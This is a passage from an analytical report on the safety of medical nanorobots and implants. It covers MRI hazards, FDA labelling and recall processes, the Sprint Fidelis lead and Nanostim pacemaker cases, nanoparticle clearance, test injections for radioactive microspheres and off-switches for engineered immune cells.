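| Scanner's imaging coils | 0.04 T/m | 25 µm/s | 0.25 µm/s | 0.003 µm/s |
| Near the tunnel mouth | 7.2 T/m | 4,600 µm/s | 46 µm/s | 0.5 µm/s |

If the patient spent five seconds in the steepest part of the field, the largest bead could move about 2.3 centimetres and the smallest only 2.5 micrometres. The movement of large beads matters in the bladder or the fluid around the brain, where little else would move them. Beads embedded in tissue would hardly move.

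A device with a permanent magnet would be much more dangerous. The 3-tesla field could twist the neodymium magnet in the experimental heart capsule with about 100 times the torque of a 30-millitesla steering field. The scan might also change the magnet. *Safety and function of programmable ventriculo-peritoneal shunt valves* reports that two types of valve could no longer be reprogrammed after exposure to 7 tesla, a field few hospitals use. A doctor should therefore remove such a capsule before any scan, while the navigation system can still move it.

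Heating seems less of a concern for iron oxide particles. The radio field in a 1.5-tesla scanner is roughly a thousand times weaker than the field that melts the ETH capsule, though it alternates about 125 times as fast. Even if heating grew with the square of both strength and frequency, the particles would produce less than 2% as much heat per second in the scanner. Larger pieces of metal would need separate tests, because the radio field can drive electric currents through them.

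Particles could also cluster, because the main field magnetises them all in the same direction. Two touching beads of 100 nanometres radius, with the magnetisation used in the table, attract each other with about a thousand times the energy of random molecular motion, easily enough to hold them together. For single iron oxide particles ten nanometres wide, the two energies are similar, so lasting chains are much less likely. Becker and Huang describe larger magnetic components that assembled themselves in a clinical scanner. In small vessels, clusters could cause blockages like those in the mouse stroke experiment.

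How long these risks last depends on the material. DNA barrels and BrainBots contain no magnetic parts, so a scanner would not pull them. The ETH capsule's nanoparticles may remain for weeks or months after it dissolves. Some designs reduce this problem by recovering the magnetic material. *Recent Advances in Microrobots Powered by Multi-Physics Field* describes a two-layer robot whose magnetic layer can be drawn away after the other layer releases the drug. Wang and colleagues point out that the field has no agreed measure of acceptable residue. Nobody can yet give a general waiting time before a scan.

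Even particles that stay still can make a scan misleading. On an MRI, iron oxide can leave dark areas that resemble old bleeding. A CT scan would avoid the magnetic field, but the capsule's tantalum shows up brightly on X-rays and might look like fresh bleeding. Doctors checking a stroke patient after tPA would need to know where the capsules had dissolved.

### What an MRI label would have to cover

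The FDA's *Testing and Labeling Medical Devices for Safety* (2023) recommends tests and labels for devices that may enter an MRI scanner. The tests cover magnetic pull and torque, heating, malfunction and image distortion. A device may be labelled "MR Safe", "MR Unsafe" or, if a patient can have a scan under stated conditions, "MR Conditional". A fourth label is for devices whose safety nobody has evaluated. Medtronic's Strata valves are MR Conditional, but the company warns that a scan can change their setting, so a doctor has to check them afterwards.

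These tests would need some adaptation for agents. In a common test of magnetic pull, testers hang the device from a thread near the scanner and measure how far it swings. The beads in the table would fail at any size, because the pull near the tunnel would be more than 30 times their weight, but a particle inside a liver cell might not move at all. Testing one particle would also miss clustering, so the manufacturer should test a realistic dose in fluid and in tissue.

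An agent's label would also need to change with time. A capsule might be MR Unsafe until it dissolves, then MR Conditional while its particles remain. If the capsule is legally a medicine, its drug label could carry the warning. The US label for ferumoxytol, an iron oxide injection for anaemia, already warns that the drug can affect MRI images for up to three months.

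## Recalling a device that is already in patients

A label can only warn about dangers the manufacturer knows of when it sells the product. When a fault is discovered later, the usual response is a recall. The FDA's *Recalls, Corrections and Removals (Devices)* includes patient monitoring among the corrections that count as recalls. A recall can therefore consist entirely of watching patients more closely while the faulty device stays inside them.

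### From a fault to a recall

*Medical Device Recalls* (2025), a report by the US Congress's auditor, the GAO, counted 3,934 recalls between October 2019 and September 2024. Manufacturers identified the problem in 96% of them, and the FDA in nearly all the rest. Some of the evidence comes from reports of deaths, injuries and malfunctions, which manufacturers must send to the FDA. The agency receives two to four million reports a year and publishes edited versions in a database called MAUDE.

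A manufacturer that corrects or removes a device to reduce a risk to health must tell the FDA within 10 working days of starting. It can write to hospitals before the agency has reviewed its plans. FDA staff then consider which injuries have already happened, which patients are most at risk, and how likely and how severe further harm would be, before putting the recall in Class I (the most serious), II or III. About 9% of the recalls in GAO's count were Class I. For Class I recalls that began in 2024, classification took an average of 32 working days, so doctors may know about a recall for six weeks before they know how dangerous the FDA thinks the fault is.

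The manufacturer also writes a recall strategy, which sets out whom it will contact and how it will check that they received and acted on the message. It may check with every recipient, with 2% of them or with none. The FDA can suggest a better strategy, but its officials say it cannot impose one on a manufacturer that started the recall itself. The officials also told GAO that they often skip progress report reviews and hospital visits because they are short of staff.

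A recall ends when the FDA decides that the manufacturer has made all reasonable efforts. For the 98 Class I recalls that had ended, the median time was 610 working days, or nearly two and a half years. The other 252 were still open, so the typical time is probably longer.

### How well the system notices faults

Nobody keeps a single public list of faults in pacemakers and defibrillators. *Clinical significance of field safety notices concerning implantable pacemakers and defibrillators* (Ren, Baruffini and colleagues, 2026) describes software that searched regulators' websites in 20 countries for safety notices, the letters in which manufacturers tell users about a fault. The software found 956 notices from 2014 to 2024, and 121 remained after the researchers removed duplicates.

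Electrical faults made up 26% of the problems as first coded. Another 40% of the notices were coded "no apparent event" because they were updates to earlier ones. When Ren and colleagues traced these to the original problems, 31% were electrical and 31% involved software. They conclude that power supply and software are the main technical weaknesses of these implants, which seems fair. Their counts do not measure how often the implants fail, though, since a single notice may cover a dozen devices or a hundred thousand. The researchers also warn of under-reporting, late notices and extra reports prompted by media coverage.

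Reporting has had long delays in the past, at least for security flaws. *Security and Privacy Qualities of Medical Devices*, a 2012 study of software recalls between 2002 and 2010, describes a test of the system in which one of the researchers reported a flaw in an external defibrillator in July 2011. The report took nine months to appear in MAUDE. The study also found that, of the four reports MAUDE listed under computer security problems, one was about a wheelchair and three were about worn or loose artificial joints.

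Some of this has improved. Security researchers can now report a flaw to the manufacturer or to CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, which publishes its own warnings. In Europe, a central database called EUDAMED is supposed to replace the search through national websites. Since May 2026, manufacturers have had to use four of its six modules, including the device register. The module for incident reports and safety notices was not one of them, so the letters that Ren and colleagues collected would still be scattered across national websites.

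### Finding the patients

Once a manufacturer knows which devices are faulty, someone has to find the patients who have them. The main tool is the unique device identifier, a code that appears on the label as text and as a barcode. The first part identifies the manufacturer and model, and the second gives details of the particular item, such as its batch or serial number and its expiry date. The FDA began requiring these codes in 2014, starting with devices in its highest risk class. If a hospital scans the code into the patient's record during the operation, it can later run a single search to find everyone who received a device from a given batch. Otherwise, staff may have to read through old operation notes.

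The FDA also orders the manufacturers of some devices to keep track of who has each one. According to *Postmarket Requirements for Medical Devices*, a guide from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals, the FDA can order this if a device's failure could have serious consequences, if the device is meant to stay implanted for more than a year, or if it sustains life outside a hospital. The manufacturer of a tracked implant must be able to give the FDA a patient's name and address within 10 working days, unless the patient has refused to share them.

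Patients in the EU can also check a recall notice themselves, without waiting for a letter, because their implant card gives the device's model, serial or batch number and manufacturer. This is most useful to people who have moved house or changed doctors, since manufacturers can easily lose track of them.

Remote monitoring also helps by identifying the devices that are failing. The Heart Rhythm Society (2018) describes how this worked for the Abbott defibrillators in which lithium clusters could short-circuit the battery. After the 2018 firmware update, a defibrillator that detected abnormal battery behaviour would vibrate to alert the patient and send a message to the doctor through the monitoring network. Abbott and the FDA advised against replacing the defibrillators as a precaution, and doctors could instead replace only those that raised an alarm.

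### The Sprint Fidelis leads

A defibrillator's leads are much harder to replace than its generator, the case that holds the battery and circuits. The generator sits just under the skin, but scar tissue grows around the leads inside the veins and the heart. In October 2007 Medtronic stopped distributing the Sprint Fidelis, a thin defibrillator lead whose internal wires broke too often. By then, doctors had implanted about 268,000 of these leads worldwide, according to *Clinical Predictors of Fidelis Lead Failure* (Birnie, Parkash and colleagues, 2012).

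A broken wire can produce electrical noise that the defibrillator mistakes for a dangerous rhythm. The defibrillator may then shock a conscious patient whose heart is beating normally, often several times in a row. The break can also stop the device from pacing the heart or delivering a shock the patient needs.

Birnie and colleagues studied 3,169 of the leads at 11 centres. They found that 5.3% had failed after three years, 10.6% after four and 16.8% after five, and the rate was still rising. Bracke and van Gelder (2015), in *Managing patients with advisory defibrillator leads*, also cite Medtronic's monitoring data on 21,500 patients, in which only 9.1% of leads had failed after five years. They point out that studies define failure differently, which may explain part of the gap.

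In its October 2007 letter to doctors, Medtronic advised against removing working leads except in unusual cases. It knew of five deaths in which a broken lead might have played a part, or 0.0018% of patients, and compared this with major complications in 1.4% to 7.3% of lead extractions. The comparison was unfair because the first number includes only deaths already linked to the lead, within about three years of its launch, while the second includes major surgery as well as death. *Medtech Insight* later reported eight more deaths, in *Thirteen Deaths Now Blamed On Medtronic's Recalled Fidelis ICD Leads*.

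Medtronic also had little data on how the leads would age. The typical lead had been in place for less than two years when the company's *An Illustration of Impact of Current Patient Management Recommendations* assumed that 1% would break over the next 12 months. In the study by Birnie and colleagues, about 5.6% of the leads that had lasted three years failed in the fourth. A manufacturer often has to give its first advice while the oldest devices are still fairly new, so doctors should expect the advice to change.

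Medtronic's advice against routine removal has nevertheless held up well. *Management of Recalled ICD Leads* (DiMarco, 2010) summarises a Canadian study in which 7.25% of operations on 469 Fidelis leads led to major complications. Surgeons extracted 248 of the leads and left another 51 in place after failing to pull them free. For the extractions alone, Bracke and van Gelder give a major complication rate of 8.1%, including one death.

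Results are better at some specialised centres. One centre had a single death in 308 Fidelis extractions, and *Extraction outcomes of implantable cardioverter-defibrillator leads vary by manufacturer and model family* reports complete removal of 98.7% of 150 Fidelis leads.

The largest comparison, *Comparative outcomes of Riata and Fidelis lead management strategies*, uses US registry data on 13,144 operations to replace the generator in patients with a working Fidelis lead or a working Riata, another recalled model. The surgeon could connect the old lead to the new generator, leave it in the body unused and add a new lead, or extract it.

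| What the surgeon did with the recalled lead | Operations | Complications in hospital | Deaths in hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept using it | 12,303 | 0.22% | 0.07% |
| Left it unused and added a new lead | 427 | 1.64% | 0.47% |
| Extracted and replaced it | 414 | 10.14% | 4.35% |

Surgeons kept using the recalled lead in about 94% of cases. The patients whose leads were extracted were younger and had fewer other illnesses, so poor general health does not explain their worse results. However, their death rate of 4.35% is based on only about 18 deaths and is more than ten times the rate at the specialised centre, so it may overstate the danger of extraction by skilled surgeons.

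Five years after the recall, more than 100,000 patients still had an active Fidelis lead, according to *Generator exchange is associated with an increased rate of Sprint Fidelis lead failure* (Lovelock, Patel and colleagues, 2012). For most of them, keeping the lead was probably the right decision. Bracke and van Gelder mention an earlier recall, of the Telectronics Accufix pacemaker lead, in which removing leads killed more patients than the faulty wire did.

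### When is removal worth the risk?

Doctors should remove a recalled lead if

F × H > R

Here F is the chance that the lead fails while the patient still needs it, H is the chance that a failure does serious harm, and R is the chance that removal does serious harm.

For a patient whose Fidelis lead has worked for five years and who will need it for another five, DiMarco's *Pacemaker Lead Recall* estimates F, the chance that the lead will fail in that time, at 23%. A constant failure rate of 5.2% a year, which Bracke and van Gelder cite from another group of patients, gives the same figure (1 − 0.948⁵). If R, the risk of serious harm from removal, is 8.1%, removal makes sense only if more than about 35% of failures do serious harm.

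Whether they do depends on the patient and on what counts as serious. The table shows several estimates of H multiplied by 23%, for comparison with an R of 8.1%.

| Patient | Harm from a failed lead | H | F × H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does not depend on pacing | A lethal rhythm while the lead is broken | 0.6% | 0.14% |
| Does not depend on pacing | Unnecessary shocks, without warning software | 69% | 16% |
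| Does not depend on pacing | Unnecessary shocks, with warning software | 17% | 3.9% |
| Depends on pacing | Symptoms from lost pacing, lower estimate | 22% | 5% |
| Depends on pacing | Symptoms from lost pacing, higher estimate | 44% | 10% |

A patient who does not depend on pacing is at risk of dying from a broken lead only if a lethal rhythm starts while the lead is broken. Bracke and van Gelder estimate that 2% to 3% of defibrillator patients a year would die without a working device. If a break goes unnoticed for three months, the chance that it kills the patient, H, is about 0.6%, and removing the lead is clearly more dangerous.

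Unnecessary shocks are far more common. They are painful and frightening but seldom fatal, and patients may reasonably disagree about whether they are as bad as a major surgical complication. For a patient who thinks they are, there is a good case for removing the lead, unless the defibrillator has software that looks for early signs of a break. With that software, there is a good case for leaving the lead in place. In one study that Bracke and van Gelder cite, 69% of patients with a failed lead had unnecessary shocks, compared with only 17% when the defibrillator had the software.

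A broken lead can stop the heart of a patient who depends on pacing. There seems to be no direct measurement of H for these patients, so the table uses a rough estimate. Among the 251 failures that Birnie and colleagues recorded, 11 patients (4.4%) had symptoms from lost pacing, and none of them died. Assuming all 11 depended on pacing, H for such patients is 22% if they made up 20% of the group and 44% if they made up 10%. The result can therefore fall on either side of 8.1%. The case for replacing the lead is stronger than this suggests if the patient has no heartbeat without pacing, because that patient could die within minutes.

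Surgeons can often avoid the dilemma by leaving the old lead in place and connecting a new one, preferably when the generator needs replacing anyway. Bracke and van Gelder found no good evidence that unused leads do much harm if surgeons cap and secure them. In the US registry, adding a lead raised the complication rate by only 1.4 percentage points compared with keeping the old one in use. If R is 1.4%, a new lead is worthwhile for everyone in the table except a patient who worries only about a lethal rhythm.

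However, the registry recorded complications only until the patient left hospital. Another study followed patients for six months and found major complications in 12.7% of those who received an additional lead, compared with 4.9% of those who received only a new generator. The difference of 7.8 points is almost as large as the risk of extraction. Doctors would probably benefit more from better evidence on complications after discharge than from more precise failure rates.

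### A pacemaker designed for retrieval

Leadless pacemakers have no wires to extract, and the first one, the Nanostim, was designed to be removable. The 42-millimetre capsule screwed into the heart wall at one end and had a button at the other. A doctor could pass a special catheter into the heart, catch the button with a snare and unscrew the capsule. *Leadless pacing*, a 2025 review, reports that doctors implanted 1,423 Nanostims between 2012 and 2017.

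Batteries in some of the Nanostim capsules later failed. *Safety and Efficacy of Leadless Pacemakers* cites a study in which doctors tried to retrieve 73 of them and succeeded 90.4% of the time. Serious complications included a capsule that drifted into the artery leading to the lungs. In another 115 patients, doctors left the capsule in place and implanted a second pacemaker, and the study reported no adverse events among them. Although the Nanostim was designed to be retrievable, doctors more often left it in place, and this was apparently safer.

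Retrieval becomes difficult when tissue covers the button. *Long-term management of leadless pacemakers* describes 34 attempts at one hospital. Doctors succeeded in all 25 patients whose capsule swung freely on live X-ray images, but in only four of the nine others. For the Micra, a newer model from Medtronic, the usual advice is to leave the device in the heart when its battery runs out. Doctors at one centre nonetheless retrieved eight of nine, after an average of about three years (*Transcatheter non-acute retrieval of the tine-based leadless ventricular pacemaker*).

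An ETH Zurich capsule is about one twenty-fifth as long as a Nanostim and has no button for a retrieval catheter to grip. A doctor might be able to catch it with a catheter in a large vessel, but only before it dissolved.

### A faulty batch of agents

Suppose hospitals use magnetic capsules like these to treat strokes, and a manufacturing error in one batch makes the iron oxide nanoparticles clump and block small vessels after the capsule dissolves.

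The first difficulty is noticing that a device is faulty. A defibrillator with a failing lead records abnormal measurements, and a doctor can often find the fault by examining that one patient. A capsule keeps no record, though its navigation system could store the X-ray images and the currents in its coils. These would help investigators find a steering error but would not show what the nanoparticles did afterwards. DNA barrels and urea-powered beads have no steering equipment, so investigators would not have even those records.

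The fault would therefore appear only as a pattern among patients who were already very ill. Suppose 6% of patients normally have a serious complication, roughly the rate of dangerous brain bleeding after ordinary tPA treatment, and the faulty batch doubles this to 12%. If 50 patients receive capsules from the batch, about six will have a complication instead of three. But about 8% of normal batches would also produce six or more, so hospitals that raised the alarm at six would wrongly suspect those batches. Among 500 patients, 60 complications instead of 30 would be hard to miss, but by then the fault would have harmed about 30 people.

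These numbers also hold only if somebody adds up the cases. If the 50 patients were spread across 25 hospitals, each hospital would see two and notice nothing. Doctors would have to report complications, including those that look like an ordinary result of the stroke, along with the batch number.

Next, investigators would want to examine a faulty capsule. This can be impossible even with a permanent implant. The 2012 study quotes a report about a stent in a patient's oesophagus, in which the manufacturer said it could not analyse the failure because the stent was still in the patient. Surgeons might recover a stent later, but never a dissolved capsule. Manufacturers could keep samples from every batch for testing, as US drug makers already have to. A stored sample would probably reveal a mistake that affected the whole batch, but would be little help if one capsule in a thousand was defective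 or if some overheated during delivery.

Reporting the fault to the FDA would work much as it does for a pacemaker. Classifying the recall would be harder, because FDA staff would have to judge both the danger of using the remaining capsules and the danger to patients who had already received them. If the nanoparticles caused harm only within the first hour, patients treated a month earlier would face little new risk, but the unused capsules could still kill someone. The recall class would presumably reflect the greater danger, so the notice should explain both.

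Removing unused stock is the most effective step in a recall, because the manufacturer knows which hospitals bought the batch and staff can take the packages off the shelf within hours of hearing about the fault. Most pacemakers affected by a recall are already in patients when the letter arrives, but a hospital that gives one patient a week a nanorobot treatment and keeps ten treatments in stock would still have many of the faulty capsules unused.

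Tracing treated patients should also be possible if hospitals scan every package before each procedure. One treatment could use dozens of capsules from more than one batch, so scanning a single package might not be enough. Nobody can put an identifier on each particle in a dose of 10¹³, but this hardly matters because they all come from the same vial.

However, the legal duty to trace patients is weaker. The FDA can order tracking for devices meant to stay implanted for more than a year, but a capsule that dissolves within an hour does not qualify on that ground, so the agency would have to justify tracking by how serious a failure would be. If the capsule is legally a medicine, the device tracking rules may not apply. The US system for tracing prescription drugs follows each package to the pharmacy or hospital but does not record which patient received it. Hospitals should therefore record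 which batch each patient received, whether or not a tracking order requires it.

Even after the hospital has found the patients, doctors usually cannot remove the nanorobots, so the comparison of F × H with R does not apply. It assumes that a doctor can remove the device before it fails. Once a capsule has dissolved or DNA barrels have been injected, the doctor can only treat the damage and monitor the patient, possibly for a long time. The exceptions are agents that stay in one piece or in one accessible place. For example, if a fault became known during the hour that the urea-powered beads spend in the bladder, the doctor could empty the bladder early.

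Telling patients about a fault can help them even when nobody can correct it. A patient who knows about the fault can mention it when new symptoms appear, and a doctor who knows that nanoparticles may have blocked small vessels will look for different problems. Similarly, most patients with the Fidelis lead kept it, but they benefited from knowing that repeated shocks could mean a broken wire.

### What the FDA can order

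If a manufacturer refuses to recall a dangerous product, the FDA's options depend heavily on whether the product is a device, a biological product or a drug.

If a device would probably cause serious harm or death, the FDA can order the company to stop distributing it and to tell doctors and hospitals to stop using it. After offering the company a hearing, the agency can extend the order to a recall. GAO found that the FDA had used this power only four times since receiving it in 1990, most recently in 1992. The orders covered a wheelchair lift, a ventilating system, a feeding pump and a disinfecting solution.

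The FDA cannot order the removal of a pacemaker from a patient. Under the statute, which Justia reproduces, a recall order must "not include recall of a device from individuals", although it must provide for notice to the people at risk. In this respect the law treats an implant and a released agent alike, and the difference between their legal categories matters only for unused stock and for warnings.

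A separate law covers biological products and lets the FDA order the recall of a batch that presents an imminent or substantial hazard to public health. The FDA has no such power over most drugs, but it can ask the company for a recall, warn the public or go to court to have the stock seized. The exception is controlled substances, such as opioids, for which it can order a recall under a provision that LegalFix's *Notification, nondistribution, and recall of controlled substances* reproduces.

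Some members of Congress have tried to close this gap. RAPS reported on one bill in the House of Representatives. In March 2026 Representative Maxine Dexter introduced another, the *Protecting Americans from Unsafe Drugs Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which would replace "controlled substance" with "drug" throughout the existing provision. By June it had not moved past committee, according to Congress Docket (2026).

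The likely classifications of the agents therefore lead to different powers:

| Agent | Likely US category | Can the FDA order a recall of unused stock? |
|---|---|---|
| Magnetic swarm that only heats a tumour | Device | Yes |
| ETH Zurich capsule with tPA | Biological product | Yes, for a hazardous batch |
| Urea-powered beads with mitomycin C | Drug | Probably not |
| BrainBots with doxorubicin | Drug | Probably not |

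Oddly, the FDA could order a recall of particles that heat a tumour but might only be able to request one for particles that carry chemotherapy. Whether it could order the second recall is uncertain, because the agency could argue that a bead or shell is the device part of a combination product and that its authority over devices applies to that part. A company could dispute this, especially if the FDA had treated the shell as an ingredient of the drug.

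If an agent needs outside equipment, the FDA could also act against the equipment. If steering magnets were dangerous when used with a faulty capsule, an order to stop using the magnets would in practice stop the treatment, even if the capsule was legally a medicine. This might also work for the light source that activates BrainBots, but not for the bladder beads, which need no special equipment.

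It is debatable how much the missing power matters in practice. Manufacturers voluntarily started all 3,934 device recalls GAO counted, and drug companies usually agree to a recall when the FDA asks. But device makers may act first partly because the agency can order a recall. A start-up whose only product is a nanorobot would have more to lose from a recall than Medtronic did in 2007, and might argue for weeks about whether a few extra complications were due to chance. In the EU, national authorities can order the withdrawal of both devices and medicines, so a company there would gain much less from having its product classed as a drug.

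## What regulators do with treatments that cannot be taken back

A recall can clear a faulty batch from hospital shelves, but the patient's body has to deal with the particles doctors have already injected. Regulators have approved several other treatments that doctors cannot take back, including radioactive beads, gene therapies and a dissolving stent. For these, doctors rely on precautions before and during treatment, and on monitoring the patient afterwards.

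### Where the particles go

Macrophages, immune cells that swallow foreign material, remove most injected particles from the blood. Many of them sit in the spleen and in the liver, where they are called Kupffer cells. *Synthesis and modification of uniform PEG-neridronate-modified magnetic nanoparticles determines prolonged blood circulation* reports that iron oxide particles typically end up 80–90% in the liver, 5–8% in the spleen and 1–2% in the bone marrow. The kidneys can also excrete particles directly, but usually only those below 10 nanometres (*Advances in Atherosclerosis Theranostics Harnessing Iron Oxide‐Based Nanoparticles*), and a BrainBot is 25 times that width.

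*Analysis of nanoparticle delivery to tumours* (Wilhelm, Tavares and colleagues, 2016) surveyed ten years of studies and found that a median of 0.7% of the nanoparticle dose reached the tumour. The University of Oxford's figure of 0.7% for intravenous drugs probably comes from this paper, but the studies tested nanoparticles in solid tumours, mostly in mice, and tell us little about drugs in general.

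Later work has mostly confirmed the number. Lin and Komperda (2026), in *Autonomous Nanomedicine*, cite an updated analysis of 534 datasets with a median of 0.67%. Its newest studies had a lower median than the older ones (0.52% against 0.74%). That difference could be due to chance, but there is no sign of improvement. Medians varied more by cancer type, from 0.21% to 1.15%. *Gold nanoparticle delivery to solid tumors*, which measured gold particles directly, found an average of 0.70%.

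Molecules that bind to the tumour seem to improve delivery only a little. *From PEGylation to Next-Generation Polymers* reports that 0.9% of the dose reaches the tumour when particles have these molecules, compared with 0.6% when they don't. DNA barrels and BrainBots both depend on such molecules, so their makers should measure where the whole dose goes.

Price and colleagues, whose argument Lin and Komperda summarise, think the share of the dose that reaches the tumour is the wrong measure. They instead compared the tumour's total exposure to particles over time with that of the blood, and found that the median tumour had about 40% as much exposure. *Approaches to Improve Macromolecule and Nanoparticle Accumulation in the Tumor Microenvironment* reports the result as 76%, perhaps because one figure is a median and the other a mean. The share of the dose also depends on the tumour's size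 relative to the body. If particles spread evenly, a half-gram tumour in a 20-gram mouse would receive 2.5% of them, but a 20-gram tumour in a 70-kilogram person would receive only 0.03%.

The objection is a good one for judging whether a drug will work. The share of the dose that reaches the target is more useful for judging safety, because it shows that more than 99% of the particles typically end up elsewhere.

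Researchers can increase the share of a dose that reaches a tumour by removing or overwhelming the liver's Kupffer cells, but this weakens the body's ability to clear particles. *Effect of removing Kupffer cells on nanoparticle tumor delivery* reports that removing these cells increased delivery up to 150 times, but still only 2% of the dose reached the tumour. In *The dose threshold for nanoparticle tumour delivery*, Ouyang, Poon and colleagues (2020) found that doses above a trillion particles overwhelmed the Kupffer cells of mice. Lin and Komperda report that up to 12% of the dose then reached the tumour. Scaled by body weight, the threshold for a person would be about 3,500 trillion particles. If each BrainBot-sized particle carried one femtogram of drug, 10 milligrams of the drug would take 10 trillion particles. That is far below the threshold, so the liver would presumably capture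 most of them.

### What "biodegradable" leaves out

Sarabi and colleagues write that biodegradable microrobots can "naturally break down and be eliminated" after use. Kong, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Advances of medical nanorobots for future cancer treatments*, describe materials that "dissolve or disappear at the end of their tasks". A doctor could do little with either statement without knowing how long the breakdown takes, what it produces and in which organ it happens.

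Iron oxide is the best-studied example, and the results vary widely. The table's data on 40-nanometre particles come from Zelepukin, Ivanov and colleagues, in *Influence of magnetic nanoparticle biotransformation on contrasting efficiency and iron metabolism*. The data on particles with a 12-nanometre core come from Portilla, Fernández-Afonso and colleagues (2022), who followed mice for 15 months in *Different coatings on magnetic nanoparticles dictate their degradation kinetics in vivo*. The last row is an older result cited in *Long-Term Clearance and Biodistribution of Magnetic Nanoparticles Assessed by AC Biosusceptometry*.

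| Iron oxide particle | Where | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 40 nm wide | Blood | Gone within 2 hours |
| 40 nm wide | Liver and spleen | Half broken down in 21 days |
| 12 nm core, acidic (DMSA) coating | Liver macrophages | Iron in 11% of cells after 15 months (9% in untreated mice) |
| 12 nm core, dextran coating | Liver macrophages | Iron in 38% of cells after 15 months |
| Type not given | Liver | Still present after 580 days |

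With a half-life of 21 days, about 5% of the particles would remain after three months. But the coating can change the half-life a great deal. Among 100-nanometre particles with different polymer coatings, half-lives in the body range from 15 to 38 days, and a solid layer of polystyrene can lengthen the half-life from 48 days to more than a year. Larger doses also break down more slowly.

That last point matters for the mice, which received 125 milligrams of iron per kilogram over two weeks. Per kilogram, this is about 17 times what a 70-kilogram person receives in one standard dose of ferumoxytol, the iron oxide injection for anaemia, so the results may exaggerate how long a small dose would last. Portilla and colleagues also used a stain that detects iron in general, so some of what remained may have been stored iron, not intact particles. They saw no lasting harm to the mice.

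The body keeps iron, so "eliminated" is the wrong word for it. People lose only about a milligram a day and cannot excrete a surplus. An ETH Zurich capsule would add a trivial amount, at most 10 milligrams, but most of it would stay in the body.

The capsule's tantalum, by contrast, hardly corrodes, which is why surgeons use it in permanent implants. Particles too large for the kidneys to filter out may therefore stay in the body for years. The urea-powered bladder beads contain slow-dissolving silica and gold that doesn't dissolve. DNA barrels are probably the easiest to clear, since enzymes in the blood usually cut unprotected DNA structures apart within hours or days. However, if a DNA sheet started a clot in the wrong vessel, the clot could remain after the sheet had broken down.

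### Rehearsing with a test injection

Doctors treat some liver tumours with radioactive microspheres, glass or resin beads about 20 to 60 micrometres wide that contain yttrium-90. The doctors release millions of beads from a catheter in the liver's artery. The beads lodge in small vessels in and around the tumour and irradiate the tissue within a few millimetres. Nobody can retrieve the beads, but their radioactivity halves every 64 hours, so they give off about 94% of their radiation in the first 11 days.

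Some beads may pass through abnormal vessels in the tumour and reach the lungs, or enter an artery that supplies the stomach. Doctors therefore rehearse the treatment, usually a week or two earlier. They inject particles of albumin, a blood protein, with a weak radioactive label, and scan the patient to see where the particles went. They can then estimate the radiation dose to the lungs:

D ≈ 50 · A · L / m

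Here D is the dose in grays, A is the planned radioactivity in gigabecquerels, L is the fraction that reaches the lungs, and m is the mass of the lungs in kilograms. If A is 3, L is 10% and the lungs weigh one kilogram, the dose is 15 grays. The usual limit is 30 grays per treatment. If the scan showed 20% reaching the lungs, the dose would be 30 grays, and the doctor would have to consider a smaller dose or a different treatment.

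Reasonable evidence supports this part of the test. In a 1995 Hong Kong series of 80 patients, five developed radiation damage to the lungs, and the test had shown more than 13% of the particles going to the lungs in all five. The test is worse at predicting where the beads will settle within the liver. In a 2013 Dutch study, test and treatment scans differed by more than 10% in about two thirds of liver segments. Albumin particles have a different shape from the beads, and a doctor may not place the catheter in the same spot twice. A newer European product uses holmium beads for both the test and the treatment, so the particles at least match.

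Doctors could easily rehearse treatment with the bladder beads in this way. They could put in beads with a scanning label but no drug or radioactive iodine, empty the bladder, scan the patient, and go ahead only if enough beads had stayed in the tumour. This might delay treatment by a few days, but most patients with bladder cancer could wait that long.

A test dose would be less informative for a DNA device. A small labelled dose without thrombin would show which organs the device reached, but not whether it had opened there, and opening in the wrong place is the main danger. A small dose may also behave differently from a large one. If the full dose were above the threshold that Ouyang and colleagues found and the test dose were below it, the test would overstate the share that goes to the liver and understate the share that goes elsewhere.

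For a magnetic capsule, a rehearsal would mean steering an empty one. A single success would prove little, because it would be likely even if the true success rate at a junction were 74%, the lowest rate compatible with the ETH tests. In a stroke, a rehearsal would also delay urgent treatment. By a widely used estimate, a patient with a large blocked artery loses 1.9 million nerve cells a minute, and so would lose 19 million during a ten-minute rehearsal. A rehearsal seems much more sensible before treating a brain tumour, where a delay of a few days usually matters less.

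### An off-switch for living cells

Engineered immune cells can multiply after the injection, so a small dose may become a large one. Some researchers therefore give the cells an off-switch, as in *Inducible apoptosis as a safety switch for adoptive cell therapy* (2011), a trial by Di Stasi and colleagues. Each cell makes an altered form of caspase 9, a protein that starts a cell's self-destruction. The protein stays inactive until a drug called AP1903 joins two copies, and then the cell dies. The drug has almost no effect on cells without the switch.

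Five patients aged 3 to 17, all with relapsed leukaemia, received donor immune cells with this switch after a stem-cell transplant. Four developed graft-versus-host disease, in which donor cells attack the patient's body. A single dose of AP1903 killed more than 90% of the modified cells within 30 minutes and ended the disease, which did not come back.

Four successes in four patients is encouraging, but the true success rate could still be as low as 40%. Evidence from other patients is also promising. UNC Lineberger, a cancer centre in North Carolina, describes a 26-year-old woman who had a severe reaction affecting her nervous system after receiving engineered cells for leukaemia. The same drug removed nearly 60% of the engineered cells in her blood within four hours and more than 90% within 24, so the switch does not always work within half an hour. Her symptoms had almost gone within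 a day.

An older switch uses a viral enzyme that turns the antiviral drug ganciclovir into a poison inside the cell. *T-cell depleted haploidentical hematopoietic cell transplantation for pediatric malignancy* reports that the switch controlled graft-versus-host disease in all 11 patients who developed the disease in one trial. *Adoptive T Cell Therapy Following Haploidentical Hematopoietic Stem Cell Transplantation* describes its drawbacks. The switch kills only dividing cells, the immune system may attack the viral enzyme, and doctors cannot treat an infection with ganciclovir or the related drug aciclovir without also killing the cells.

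Neither switch removes every cell. *Engineered TCR-T Cell Immunotherapy in Anticancer Precision Medicine* notes that modified cells were still in the blood one or two weeks after AP1903 treatment. The surviving cells may be an advantage because they can go on fighting infections, but they would be a serious weakness if even one could grow into a cancer.

A non-living agent has no self-destruct process to trigger, so its makers would need another kind of off switch. The nearest equivalent is melting a magnetic capsule on command, but doing so releases the drug.

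A closer precedent for DNA devices is pegnivacogin, an experimental blood thinner made from an aptamer. Doctors could neutralise it within minutes by injecting a second strand that paired with the first. A similar strand might block the aptamers on a DNA sheet before they bound to anything, though it would not dissolve a clot that had already formed. An antidote for one danger may also be no help with another. Pegnivacogin's developers stopped a trial of more than 3,000 patients in 2014 because some had severe allergic reactions, which the antidote was not designed to treat.

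For the bladder beads, doctors could try acetohydroxamic acid, a drug that blocks urease in some urinary infections. It might stop the beads from producing ammonia, but it would not affect the radiation. Emptying the bladder would also be quicker.

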